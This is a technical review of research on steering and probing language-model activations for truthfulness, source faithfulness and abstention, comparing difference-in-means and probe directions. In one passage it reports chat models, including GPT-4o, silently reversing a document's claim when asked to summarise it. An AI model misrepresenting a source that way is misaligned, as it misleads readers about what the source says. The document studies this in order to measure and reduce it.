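*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for the difference in means. If the same vector is added to every negative example, the average squared distance to their positive partners is smallest when that vector is the average of the paired differences. The proof is sound, because an average minimises squared error, but it concerns distance between activations rather than behaviour. Copying a confound from the positive examples also brings the activations closer.

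Im and Li's experiments support the same conclusion. On multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours with Llama 2 7B chat, steering with the difference in means worked better than steering with a classifier's direction for every behaviour. For refusal, 90% of the steered model's answers showed the intended behaviour, against 80% with the classifier. Im and Li label the classifier's direction as inference-time intervention, although Li and colleagues had preferred the difference in means. Im and Li also limited the multiplier to 3 for every method and note that a classifier's vector can be much too short, so part of the gap may come from weaker steering, as in the 2023 comparison.

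Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by comparing directions at the same side effect. They also test directions between the two extremes, using the family

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula makes full use of the covariance to cancel noise. When $\lambda$ is large, the covariance hardly matters and $w_\lambda$ approaches $\Delta\mu$. In the two-coordinate example, $w_\lambda$ points along $(1, -0.8/(1+\lambda))$, so it goes from (1,−0.8) at $\lambda = 0$ to (1,−0.4) at $\lambda = 1$ and almost (1,0) at $\lambda = 100$. Because activations differ in scale between models, they measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension.

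They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions, on truthfulness (TruthfulQA answers) and sentiment (Yelp reviews). For each direction, they found the strength that produced a fixed KL divergence on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences and measured the steering effect at that strength. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the log-probability gap between the true answer and the most probable false one.

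The best probes lay near $\lambda = \tau$, or at up to $3\tau$ for sentiment, and had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference in means had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.89, but the strongest steering came from directions much closer to it than the best probes were, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. On truthfulness, the best probe moved the answer gap only 21% to 64% as far as the difference in means did. The contrast was most striking in Gemma, where the difference in means for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, hardly better than guessing, but steered about as well as any other direction in the family.

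A simple calculation explains much of this. If only the component along the difference in means affects the answer, a direction's effect depends on its cosine similarity with that difference and on how strongly it can be applied without exceeding the permitted side effect. At $\lambda = \tau$, the cosine similarity was 0.25 to 0.46, and the directions could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as the difference in means. The calculation predicts the shape of the steering curve well in all six combinations of model and concept, but it underestimates the effects in Gemma.

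Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probing direction was. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference in means did not steer at all. The combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are far from 60 independent confirmations. The truthfulness results also all depend on TruthfulQA. If the vectors partly encode the style of its true answers, raising the probability of that style would count as steering towards truth. The sentiment results make it less likely that the gap between the best steering and probing directions is a quirk of one dataset.

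### The less stable results

The 59 cases show that the best steering direction is closer to the difference in means than the best probe is. They do not show that the difference in means is itself the best choice, or even that it always beats a good probe. In the main experiments, the probe read one text and the steering acted on a slightly different one, with an added instruction for truthfulness or a shortened review for sentiment. The table compares these experiments with a control that matched the texts. Each figure is the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ divided by that of the difference in means:

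| Concept | Model | Main experiment | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the sentiment results look much more like the truthfulness ones. Gemma's value is 1.30 because removing the instruction cut the effect of the difference in means from 0.56 to 0.19, while the direction at $\tau$ also lost some of its effect. The best steering direction there, at $3\tau$ to $10\tau$, was still closer to the difference in means than the best probe was.

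The advantage of intermediate directions is also unstable. For sentiment, they steered 27% to 56% better than the difference in means in the main experiments, but with matched texts the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, they had an advantage at some layers but not others. They also did better in Llama and Qwen when Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations towards the direction instead of adding it. However, this test favoured them, because the rotation acted more strongly on the test questions than on the neutral sentences used to set its strength. For a third concept, "unknown", the probe steered almost as well as the difference in means in two of the three models.

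The effects on truthfulness were moderate. In the main experiments, steering with the difference in means changed the answer gap by 0.33 to 0.60, which multiplies the odds of the true answer over its closest rival by about 1.4 to 1.8. Sadeghi and Becker did not count how often the preferred answer changed.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

A layer that works well for detecting truth can also work poorly for steering. In Llama, the best probe for truthfulness still had an AUROC of 0.937 at layer 28 of 32, but steering with the difference in means at that layer moved the answer gap by only 0.011, compared with 0.455 at layer 10. Sadeghi and Becker allowed a larger side effect at layer 28, so a stricter limit on side effects doesn't explain the drop. A likely reason is that information about truth stays in the residual stream after the model has finished using it to choose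 an answer.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar gap in models that handle text, images and sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes were most accurate at layer 27, but steering worked best at layer 20. Across three models, the best steering layers were all between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best probing layers ranged from 29% to the end. In one model, the best probing layer came before the best steering layer, so the best steering layer can't be predicted from the best probing layer by a simple rule.

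A low cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector is weak evidence that detection and steering need different directions, because the vectors may come from different data. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probes for human values had an average absolute cosine of 0.025 to 0.037 with contrast directions in Llama-3.1-8B, about two to three times what random vectors would give. But the probes separated texts that involved a value from texts that did not, whereas the contrast directions came from conditioning the model's writing on that value. When Sadeghi and Becker computed both kinds of direction from the same activations, the cosine was about ten times higher.

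Good detection can still be a sign that steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found across 36 datasets that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative activations were further apart. This was true whether the direction separating them came from the difference in means, a discriminant or a logistic probe. A probe can therefore help decide whether a property is worth trying to steer, even if the probe's direction is the wrong one to add.

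### Steering with general and domain-specific truth directions

The general truth directions that Ying and colleagues found with a joint probe detected every kind of lie in their data. To see whether such directions also affect answers, they steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

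$$\Delta = \log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

with and without steering. They compared 14 domain-specific directions with one general direction, adding each at layer 15 with the same multiplier.

The domain-specific directions raised $\Delta$ by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be useful for monitoring models but not for steering them, perhaps because only the specific directions within them affect what the model says.

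These changes are very small. If the model put 60% of the two answers' combined probability on the correct one, a rise of 0.05 would make that 61.2%, and a fall of 0.07 would make it 58.3%. The model would change its preference only if the two answers were almost tied. The effect was also close to zero when the model favoured the wrong answer, which is when steering would be most useful. It was largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model was already confident and right. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed confidence without reliably changing answers.

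With effects this small, it would help to know how much random vectors of the same length change $\Delta$. The test also used only one multiplier, so the ranking could differ with stronger steering.

The questions favoured the domain-specific directions because most of these came from datasets of facts. The general direction also had to classify sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The general direction may therefore have failed because it included sycophancy, not because it was general. Testing a joint direction from the factual datasets alone would distinguish these explanations.

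All of these directions came from trained probes, so they may include the noise-cancelling components that make good detectors poor steering vectors. Combining more datasets gives a probe more noise to cancel, which could by itself make the general direction steer worse. Repeating the test with difference-in-means directions would show whether the poor steering comes from the directions being general or from using probes to find them.

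Steering can have much larger effects when the task is to label statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) steered four models with differences in means between true and false statements and, except in Qwen, changed almost all of the models' true-or-false labels. The experiment used whichever layer and strength changed the most labels, whereas Ying and colleagues used a single setting. Changing a label is also easier than improving an answer, because a vector that only favours the word "false" would change every "true" label, including the correct ones.

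## Truth, support and knowledge

Making a model more "factual" can mean making its claims true, limiting them to what a supplied text supports, or stopping it from answering when it doesn't know the answer. A claim is true if it matches the world, and supported if the supplied text or evidence backs it. A model knows the answer to a question if it can produce that answer from what it learned in training. Researchers usually test this by asking the question several times and checking whether the model is consistently right.

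In ordinary examples these properties tend to go together, so a vector computed from such examples can mix them. The cases that pull them apart look like this:

| What the model writes | True? | Does the text support it? | Does the model know the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary repeating a document's claim that any dose of radiation kills at once | No | Yes | Yes |
| A capital city, from memory, when told to use only a passage that leaves it out | Yes | No | Yes |
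| A room number copied from an office memo | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lucky guess at the year of an obscure battle | Yes | No | No |
| The wrong national animal, for a question it usually gets right | No | No | Yes |

A vector for truth could make the model correct the radiation document's claim in its summary, which would make the summary less faithful to its source. A vector for support should make the model keep the claim in the summary and leave the capital city out of the answer. A vector for knowledge might make the model replace the lucky guess with "I don't know", even though the guess was correct.

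### What each contrast isolates

In the additive model used earlier, a difference in means contains the truth, support and knowledge vectors, each scaled by how much the share of examples with that property differs between the two sets. Suppose a researcher compares supported and unsupported claims in news summaries, and 95% of the supported claims are true but 35% of the unsupported ones are. The difference then contains the full support vector and 0.6 of the truth vector. Adding false claims that the document supports and true claims that it does not mention, until the two shares are equal, would remove the truth component.

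Each of the contrasts that researchers use has its own likely confound:

| Contrast | Intended difference | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and invented claims in summaries | Support | Truth |
| A question with and without the evidence it needs | Support | Whether the model is about to answer |
| Documents making a true or a false claim | Truth | Harmfulness of the claim |
| Known and unknown questions | Knowledge | Familiar names; whether the model is about to abstain |

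### Vectors from supported and unsupported claims

*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses the most direct method of finding a support vector, which is to train linear probes to separate supported spans of text from hallucinated ones. On news summaries, a probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an F1 score of 0.98 at layer 17. F1 combines the share of flagged spans that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated spans that the probe flags, and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe on GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model, reached 0.78.

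On a synthetic set of contradictions, the best F1 scores were only 0.70 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.84 for Gemma 2 27B. A score of 0.70 may mean very little, because a probe that flagged everything would score 0.67 if half the examples were contradictions. The near-perfect result on news could therefore depend substantially on cues that accompany hallucination in news summaries, including falsehood. *A Single Direction of Truth* treats the steady scores across the middle layers as support for a single direction, but says they don't establish that it is unique. Despite the paper's title, its probes target agreement with a text rather than truth.

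A cleaner contrast keeps the question and changes only the evidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 3,344 such pairs in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. One passage in each pair contains the information needed to answer, and the other is the same passage with that information replaced, removed or made vague. Models should answer from the first passage and say "I don't know" when given the second. The question, its correct answer and the model's prior knowledge stay the same, so the two cases differ mainly in whether the passage supports an answer.

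Of the 39 models tested, 35 answered without enough evidence much more often than they abstained when they had enough. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.7% of the questions whose passage was insufficient and declined to answer 8.7% of those whose passage was sufficient. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage no longer contained it, as in the capital-city case. Within most model families, the larger models did so more often.

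Some passages contradict real-world facts, which helps separate what the passage supports from what is true and what the model knows. Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 84.5% of the time when the passage was accurate, but 29.6% when an altered passage gave a false answer to the same question. It abstained on 18.5% of the altered passages and gave some other answer on about 52%, which may often have been the real-world answer.

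Zhang and colleagues studied behaviour and training and did not compute any directions. Their pairs would still work well for separating support from the decision to answer, because the models' errors are cases where the two differ. Llama answered on nearly half of the insufficient passages, which would give a researcher many unsupported cases in which the model was about to answer.

The training experiments also show that problems can arise when the two sides of a contrast come from different sources. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on sufficient passages from one kind of question and insufficient passages from another. The two kinds were single-hop questions, which need one fact, and multi-hop questions, which need several facts combined.

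| Training data | Multi-hop: answered without evidence | Multi-hop: abstained with evidence | Single-hop: answered without evidence | Single-hop: abstained with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both passages for every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

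When the sources were mismatched, the model largely learned to answer one kind of question and decline the other. A difference in means computed from the same data would be confounded by the kind of question.

### Documents that make false claims

Chat models also misreport what a document says when it conflicts with their beliefs. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents. Each document follows a template that presents a claim as the conclusion of a large research study. In most pairs, one document's claim agrees with what models generally believe and the other's conflicts with it. The remaining pairs concern political, historical or scientific questions on which models have no confident belief. Models summarised each document, and a summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

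All 22 models and training checkpoints were less faithful to documents they disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was close to zero on questions where the model had no confident belief. Some models hedged or refused, while others reversed the claim without indicating the change. For example, one document claimed that radiation kills immediately at any dose. The prompt told GPT-4o to report what the document said, but GPT-4o summarised it as a study that had refuted the claim.

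GPT-4o's summary would pass a test of truth alone, because radiation does not kill at every dose. But it badly misrepresents the document and would lead readers to believe that the study found the opposite of what it actually found.

### The override direction

Zahraei and colleagues looked for the cause of this behaviour inside Gemma 3 27B. For 82 of the pairs, they subtracted one document's last-token activation from the other's. At layer 30, the main axis of these differences explained 75.6% of their variance, and 80 of the 82 pointed the same way along it.

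Adding a vector along the corresponding direction at layer 25 raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% on 100 cases, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On a smaller set, the benefit grew with steering strength, peaked, and collapsed at about twice the best strength. Removing the direction also made most of the unfaithful summaries in a small, hand-picked set faithful, which is causal evidence that Gemma's rewriting depends on that direction.

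Zahraei and colleagues call it an "override direction" and give two reasons for caution. When they translated it into output words at layer 41, one side corresponded to "according" and its equivalents in more than ten languages, and the other to words such as "despite", "unfortunately" and "although". They interpret this as a difference between the language of reporting a source and the language of distancing oneself from it, not as a representation of faithfulness as a value. They also advise against treating the direction as a clean control because of the collapse at high strength.

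The words at layer 41 are only indirect evidence about the steering, because the vector was added at layer 25, where the direction did not translate into interpretable words.

The way the pairs were built is another reason not to call the override direction a "faithfulness direction". Both documents in a pair support their own claim, so the subtraction cancels support but not truth. By construction, the direction is closer to a truth vector than to a support vector, although steering with it changed how Gemma reported its source. It may also encode harm, because the false claims are often offensive or dangerous. Of the 82 pairs, 55 concern social bias and 14 concern health and safety.

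Testing the vector on documents with false arithmetic would help to separate these possibilities, because such claims contradict what the model has learned but harm nobody. Gemma 3 27B has plenty of room to improve on documents about facts and mathematics, where its faithfulness gap was 18.6 points, almost the same as the 18.9 points on safety topics. A second test should measure invented details, because a model that writes "according to the study" more readily could also attribute to the study findings that it does not contain.

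It is also unclear whether steering improves faithfulness more than an explicit instruction does. Instructing Gemma 3 27B to report only what the document says raised its faithfulness from 85.0% to 93.5% on all 940 documents in the conflicting set. The steering experiment used fewer cases and started from a lower rate, so the two gains are not directly comparable. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the same instruction lowered faithfulness from 86.7% to 80.1%, mainly because it also banned the disclaimers the model had been using to report a claim while openly disagreeing with it.

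### How context changes a truth vector

A truth vector computed from bare statements might not fit a prompt that also contains a document. *How Context Shapes Truth* measures how far adding a document turns the vector. The study told four models to continue the text by supporting or refuting each statement, with and without a relevant document. It labelled the two continuations true or false according to the facts, then subtracted the activation before the false one from the activation before the true one.

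The vectors found with and without context were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models. It then held steady or widened, and the vectors never pointed in exactly the same direction. If two vectors are 60 degrees apart, steering along one moves the activations only half as far along the other, so the effect of a vector found without documents could be considerably weaker when a prompt includes them.

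However, the angle does not depend on which statements are true. Let $d_k$ be the activation for supporting statement $k$ minus the activation for refuting it, and let $d_k^c$ be the same difference with context. The truth vectors are $s_k d_k$ and $s_k d_k^c$, where $s_k$ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{(s_k d_k)\cdot(s_k d_k^c)}{\lVert s_k d_k\rVert\,\lVert s_k d_k^c\rVert} = \frac{d_k\cdot d_k^c}{\lVert d_k\rVert\,\lVert d_k^c\rVert}$$

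because $s_k^2 = 1$. Reversing every truth label would leave all the angles unchanged. The angles therefore show how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, which may or may not involve the model's view of its truth. The same applies to the study's finding that context often lengthens the vector, by up to 34% in Llama's last layer.

Passages that contradicted what a model had learned turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. Because any added text alters the activations at the end of the prompt, *How Context Shapes Truth* also tested random characters, random words and unrelated passages. In Llama's last layer, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than these controls did, while agreeing passages turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees further. When the passages were legal documents,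 random text generally turned Llama's vector further than they did, so a large angle alone does not show that a model has used a passage.

### Errors made despite knowledge

When no document is supplied, a model can answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by asking three models each trivia question six times, taking the most probable answer once and sampling an answer five times. It counted a question as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none were. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between.

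They then asked the known questions again with different prompts, including realistic requests for help and instructions to be accurate. The models now got 4% to 14% of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The instruction may not be the only cause, because the original prompt had three example questions and the new prompt had only one.

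Simhi and colleagues reasoned that steering adds no facts, so it should correct errors mainly where the model already has the answer. For each kind of error, they computed the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones, and added it to 48 attention heads, as in inference-time intervention. The table gives the range over four kinds of prompt:

| Model | Errors from ignorance corrected | Errors despite knowledge corrected |
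|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.7–6.6% | 18.1–21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7–7.5% | 13.4–16.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2–7.4% | 13.6–18.5% |

The gap appears in every model and with every kind of prompt, which is good evidence that the two kinds of error differ. It is weaker evidence that steering retrieves knowledge, because a model that gives the right answer six times out of six in one format may return to that answer after almost any disturbance. Steering with a random vector would show how often that happens.

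The two vectors also compare different sets of answers. If the correct answers came from known questions, the vector for errors despite knowledge compares right and wrong answers with knowledge held fixed. The vector for errors from ignorance compares right answers to known questions with wrong answers to unknown ones, so it mixes truth with knowledge, which could explain some of its failure. Applying each vector to both kinds of error would separate the effect of the vector from that of the questions.

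The few corrections among errors from ignorance are not necessarily lucky guesses either. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly in each sample will get all five samples wrong 59% of the time, so the model probably partly knows the answers to some of the "unknown" questions.

Even in the best case, steering corrected just over a fifth of the errors that models made despite knowing the right answer. Simhi and colleagues also found that models can be highly certain when they make such errors, and that general methods for reducing hallucination fail disproportionately on these high-certainty cases.

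### Steering towards "unknown"

A model that can't produce the right answer can still decline to give a wrong one. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, telling the models that they could reply "I don't know". They also collected six answers to each question, a main answer and five samples. If none was correct and the main answer was wrong rather than "I don't know", they called it a confident error when at least four of the five samples repeated the same wrong answer, and an uncertain error when at most two did.

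Their "unknown" vector is the average activation for questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average for questions with at least one. They added it at the end of the prompt and compared it with a random vector that had the same side effect on neutral text. The table shows the change in the share of questions on which each model abstained, in percentage points:

| Questions, by original answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
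|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random vector | +7 | +9 | +1 |

By these figures, Gemma replaced about 70 wrong answers with abstentions and lost five correct ones. But most of its wrong answers remained, because it had made 576 confident errors and only 328 uncertain ones. Confident errors are also the hardest for users to catch by asking again.

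Stronger random vectors also turned many more uncertain errors than confident ones into abstentions. This suggests that uncertain answers are easier to change with any steering vector, so the "unknown" vector's larger effect on them does not show that it responds specifically to uncertainty. Its advantage over random vectors is that it produces far more abstentions for the same side effect.

What the vector represents is less certain, because abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the examples with no correct answer. The vector therefore mainly separates questions that a model will decline from questions that it will answer correctly, and could represent the upcoming "I don't know" more than the lack of knowledge. As with knowledge-based refusal, comparing answered questions with declined ones does not show why the model declines. A vector computed from wrong answers alone would be a better test,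 but Sadeghi and Becker did not try one.

The vector rarely helped a model find an answer it was capable of giving. Sadeghi and Becker looked at questions where the main answer was wrong but at least one of five sampled answers was right. Steering corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models, while the random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The groups were small, with 71, 33 and 35 questions, so 3% is one question. The results provide no evidence that pushing a model towards "unknown" also helps it retrieve correct answers.

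Conditional steering, which steers only the questions that a probe flags, reduced the loss of correct answers in Llama and Qwen. For an equal loss of correct answers, it turned more uncertain errors into abstentions than steering every question did (29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma). The probe separated uncertain from confident errors no better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer.

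### Hallucination neurons

Other work looks for hallucination in single neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP. Earlier research found that the activity of fewer than 0.1% of these neurons could predict when a model would answer a trivia question wrongly. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on neuron activity in six domains and tested each one on the other five. Averaged over five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.783 on the domain used for training and 0.563 on the others.

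These classifiers weigh a small selection of neurons rather than using directions in the residual stream, so the drop does not show that a truth or support vector would transfer equally badly. The selection is also unstable: when Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, an average of only 47% of the neurons chosen in at least one run were chosen in both. Finding different neurons in two domains is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, and the fall in AUROC is much better evidence that something fails to transfer.

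Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons for different types of knowledge. But their domains differ in task as well as knowledge, and they count every wrong answer as a hallucination. In the trivia questions, a wrong answer may come from a missing fact. In the financial test, the model identifies the sentiment of a supplied sentence, so a wrong answer is a misreading. In the code test, it judges whether a program has a security flaw, which depends more on analysis than recall. Even the classifiers trained on that domain averaged only 0.585 on it. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on missing facts to detect misreadings.

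The pattern of transfer fits this explanation. Transfer was best between law and science, with average AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains require structured reasoning, but both tests are also multiple choice. At the other extreme, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements in one model. They interpret this as a sign that neurons play opposite roles in the two domains. But in a task with two possible answers, errors may cluster on one of them, and a classifier that had learned to recognise that answer would score below 0.5 wherever errors clustered on the other.

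In three of the models, Vaddi and Vaddi switched the neurons off or multiplied their activity by up to three, and the rate of wrong answers changed by less than one percentage point. A classifier can evidently use these neurons to predict hallucinations, but changing so few neurons does not prevent or cause hallucinations.

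## Transfer of steering to new prompts and datasets

A steering vector is useful only if it works on prompts that nobody used to compute it. Researchers use the word "generalisation" for success on any of four quite different kinds of prompt:

- new questions from the dataset that supplied the vector
- questions from that dataset inside a differently worded prompt
- questions from another dataset
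- open-ended requests, when the vector came from multiple-choice questions

Success on new questions from the same dataset is the weakest evidence of transfer, because those questions share the dataset's confounds. Changing the surrounding prompt does not remove those confounds, but testing on a new dataset can expose them. Open-ended requests are an even harder test, because a vector that changes which of two listed answers the model chooses may not lead it to write either answer when neither is listed.

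### Effects on individual questions

Most studies report a steering vector's average effect, which can hide examples where steering has the opposite effect. Suppose steering raises a model's preference for the intended answer by 2 units on 60 of 100 questions and lowers it by 1 unit on the other 40. The average change is +0.8, the same as if the preference had risen by 0.8 on every question.

Tan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how much the effect varies between questions and between prompts. They used 40 datasets, mostly sets of 1,000 model-written questions about an assistant's opinions, personality and attitude to its own power, along with TruthfulQA and a sycophancy dataset. The models were Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen 1.5 14B chat. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, over the alternative, $y^-$:

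$$m(\alpha) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to $m$ at seven steering strengths $\alpha$. A slope of 2 means that raising $\alpha$ by 1 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 7.4. If the slope is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half were negative. In some datasets, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, the slopes formed two clusters. The vectors' bias towards "Yes" or a particular answer letter could produce such clusters. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of the variation was unexplained. A negative slope does not always change the model's answer, because the original preference may be too strong to reverse.

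### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues then changed the prompt by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either as the system prompt or before the user's question. For TruthfulQA, the sentences were "You always respond truthfully" and "You always respond untruthfully". They tested vectors from neutral prompts on these changed prompts. They also tested vectors computed under an encouraging system prompt on questions with a discouraging sentence, and the reverse.

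Datasets that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets and doesn't measure how strong the steering is. On average, steering was weaker under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts that produced similar behaviour in the unsteered model. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The relationship is weak, but it is a problem in practice because people mostly want to use steering when the model does not already behave as they wish.

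### Predicting which behaviours steer reliably

Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in Llama and Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), although each model had its own vectors. Something about the behaviours or their datasets therefore makes some behaviours easier to steer than others.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations of Llama 2 7B chat. It measured the separation between the positive and negative sets, and how consistently the paired differences point in one direction. The measure of consistency was the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. Across 36 datasets, those with more consistent differences tended to show stronger steering and have fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Both correlations were statistically significant.

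Consistency might matter because the steering vector is the average of the pairs' differences. If three pairs have differences of (2,0), (2,0) and (−1,0), the steering vector is (1,0). If the model's answer to each question depends on movement along that question's own difference, adding (1,0) helps with the first two questions and pushes the model the wrong way on the third.

Adding more pairs does not solve this problem. If each difference has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the true average and otherwise varies independently, the average of $n$ differences has a cosine similarity with the true average of roughly

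$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1/c^2 - 1)/n}}$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $n = 100$, this is about 0.95. The vector is stable even though a typical pair's difference is more than 70 degrees away from it. In the Llama experiments, vectors from 100 pairs usually had a similarity above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, even for behaviours that steered badly. Getting nearly the same vector from fresh examples therefore shows that the average is stable, but not that the vector suits individual questions.

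Changing how the pairs were written did not help much either. The study compared seven formats, which varied in whether the text included the answer, an instruction to show the behaviour, or five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and a dataset that steered well with one format tended to steer well with the others. The study concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. The results are also consistent with some datasets mixing several behaviours under one name. All of these tests used new questions from the same datasets, so neither consistency nor separation has yet been shown to predict transfer to a different dataset.

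### Held-out gains and held-out costs

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then fixed both before any further test. The chosen strength had the largest effect of those that kept accuracy loss on three general benchmarks within a set limit.

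The intended effects of steering were almost the same on new questions from the same datasets. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, steering moved the probability of the chosen answer by an average of 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the new ones, and the effects on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

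The limits on lost accuracy held much less reliably. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings kept both their effect and their accuracy on new questions, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points. The result for 1 point is probably too pessimistic, as Raj acknowledges, because a setting failed if the lower end of its confidence interval crossed the limit. If steering changed 3% of the answers to a benchmark of 1,172 questions, for better and worse equally often, the interval would still reach about 1 point below zero, so a vector that caused no net loss of accuracy could fail.

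At the 3-point limit, accuracy also fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the three benchmarks. The test used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of 56 settings, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one vector.

### New datasets

Raj tested whether sycophancy vectors transfer between subjects by computing them from questions about language-technology research and applying them to political questions, and vice versa. Testing both transfers on four models, with steering towards and away from sycophancy, gave 16 conditions. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of them, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only 9.

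Among the nine conditions where the vector had clearly worked on its own subject, the median effect on the new subject was 46.5% of the original, but results varied widely. One vector in Mistral had the opposite effect on the new subject, at about 70% of the original size, while one in Llama 3.1 had more than two and a half times its original effect. Some of these ratios are extreme because the original effects were small, but the median is still a poor predictor of how well any particular vector will transfer.

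Raj also applied the hallucination vectors, unchanged, to 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The vectors moved the answers as intended in 7 of 8 conditions, and all seven confidence intervals excluded zero. The effects ranged from 0.035 to 0.092 in the probability of the chosen answer. In the eighth condition, steering Qwen2.5 away from hallucination slightly favoured the false answers.

This is good evidence that the vectors encode more than the quirks of one dataset, but they may not encode truth. In the hallucination dataset, the factual answer often rejects a false premise, and in TruthfulQA, true answers open with a negation far more often than false ones. A vector for contradicting the question would therefore transfer between the two datasets.

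Transfer in the other direction, from TruthfulQA to ordinary trivia, avoids some of this problem. *Steering When Necessary* took the probes and vectors it had found on TruthfulQA and applied them without retraining to multiple-choice versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table gives the scores for Llama 2 7B chat, based on the probability that the model assigns to true answers:

| Question set | No steering | Inference-time intervention | Adaptive steering |
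|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 51.07 | 57.15 | 66.58 |
| Natural Questions | 49.54 | 56.50 | 59.25 |
| TriviaQA | 61.22 | 66.49 | 67.55 |

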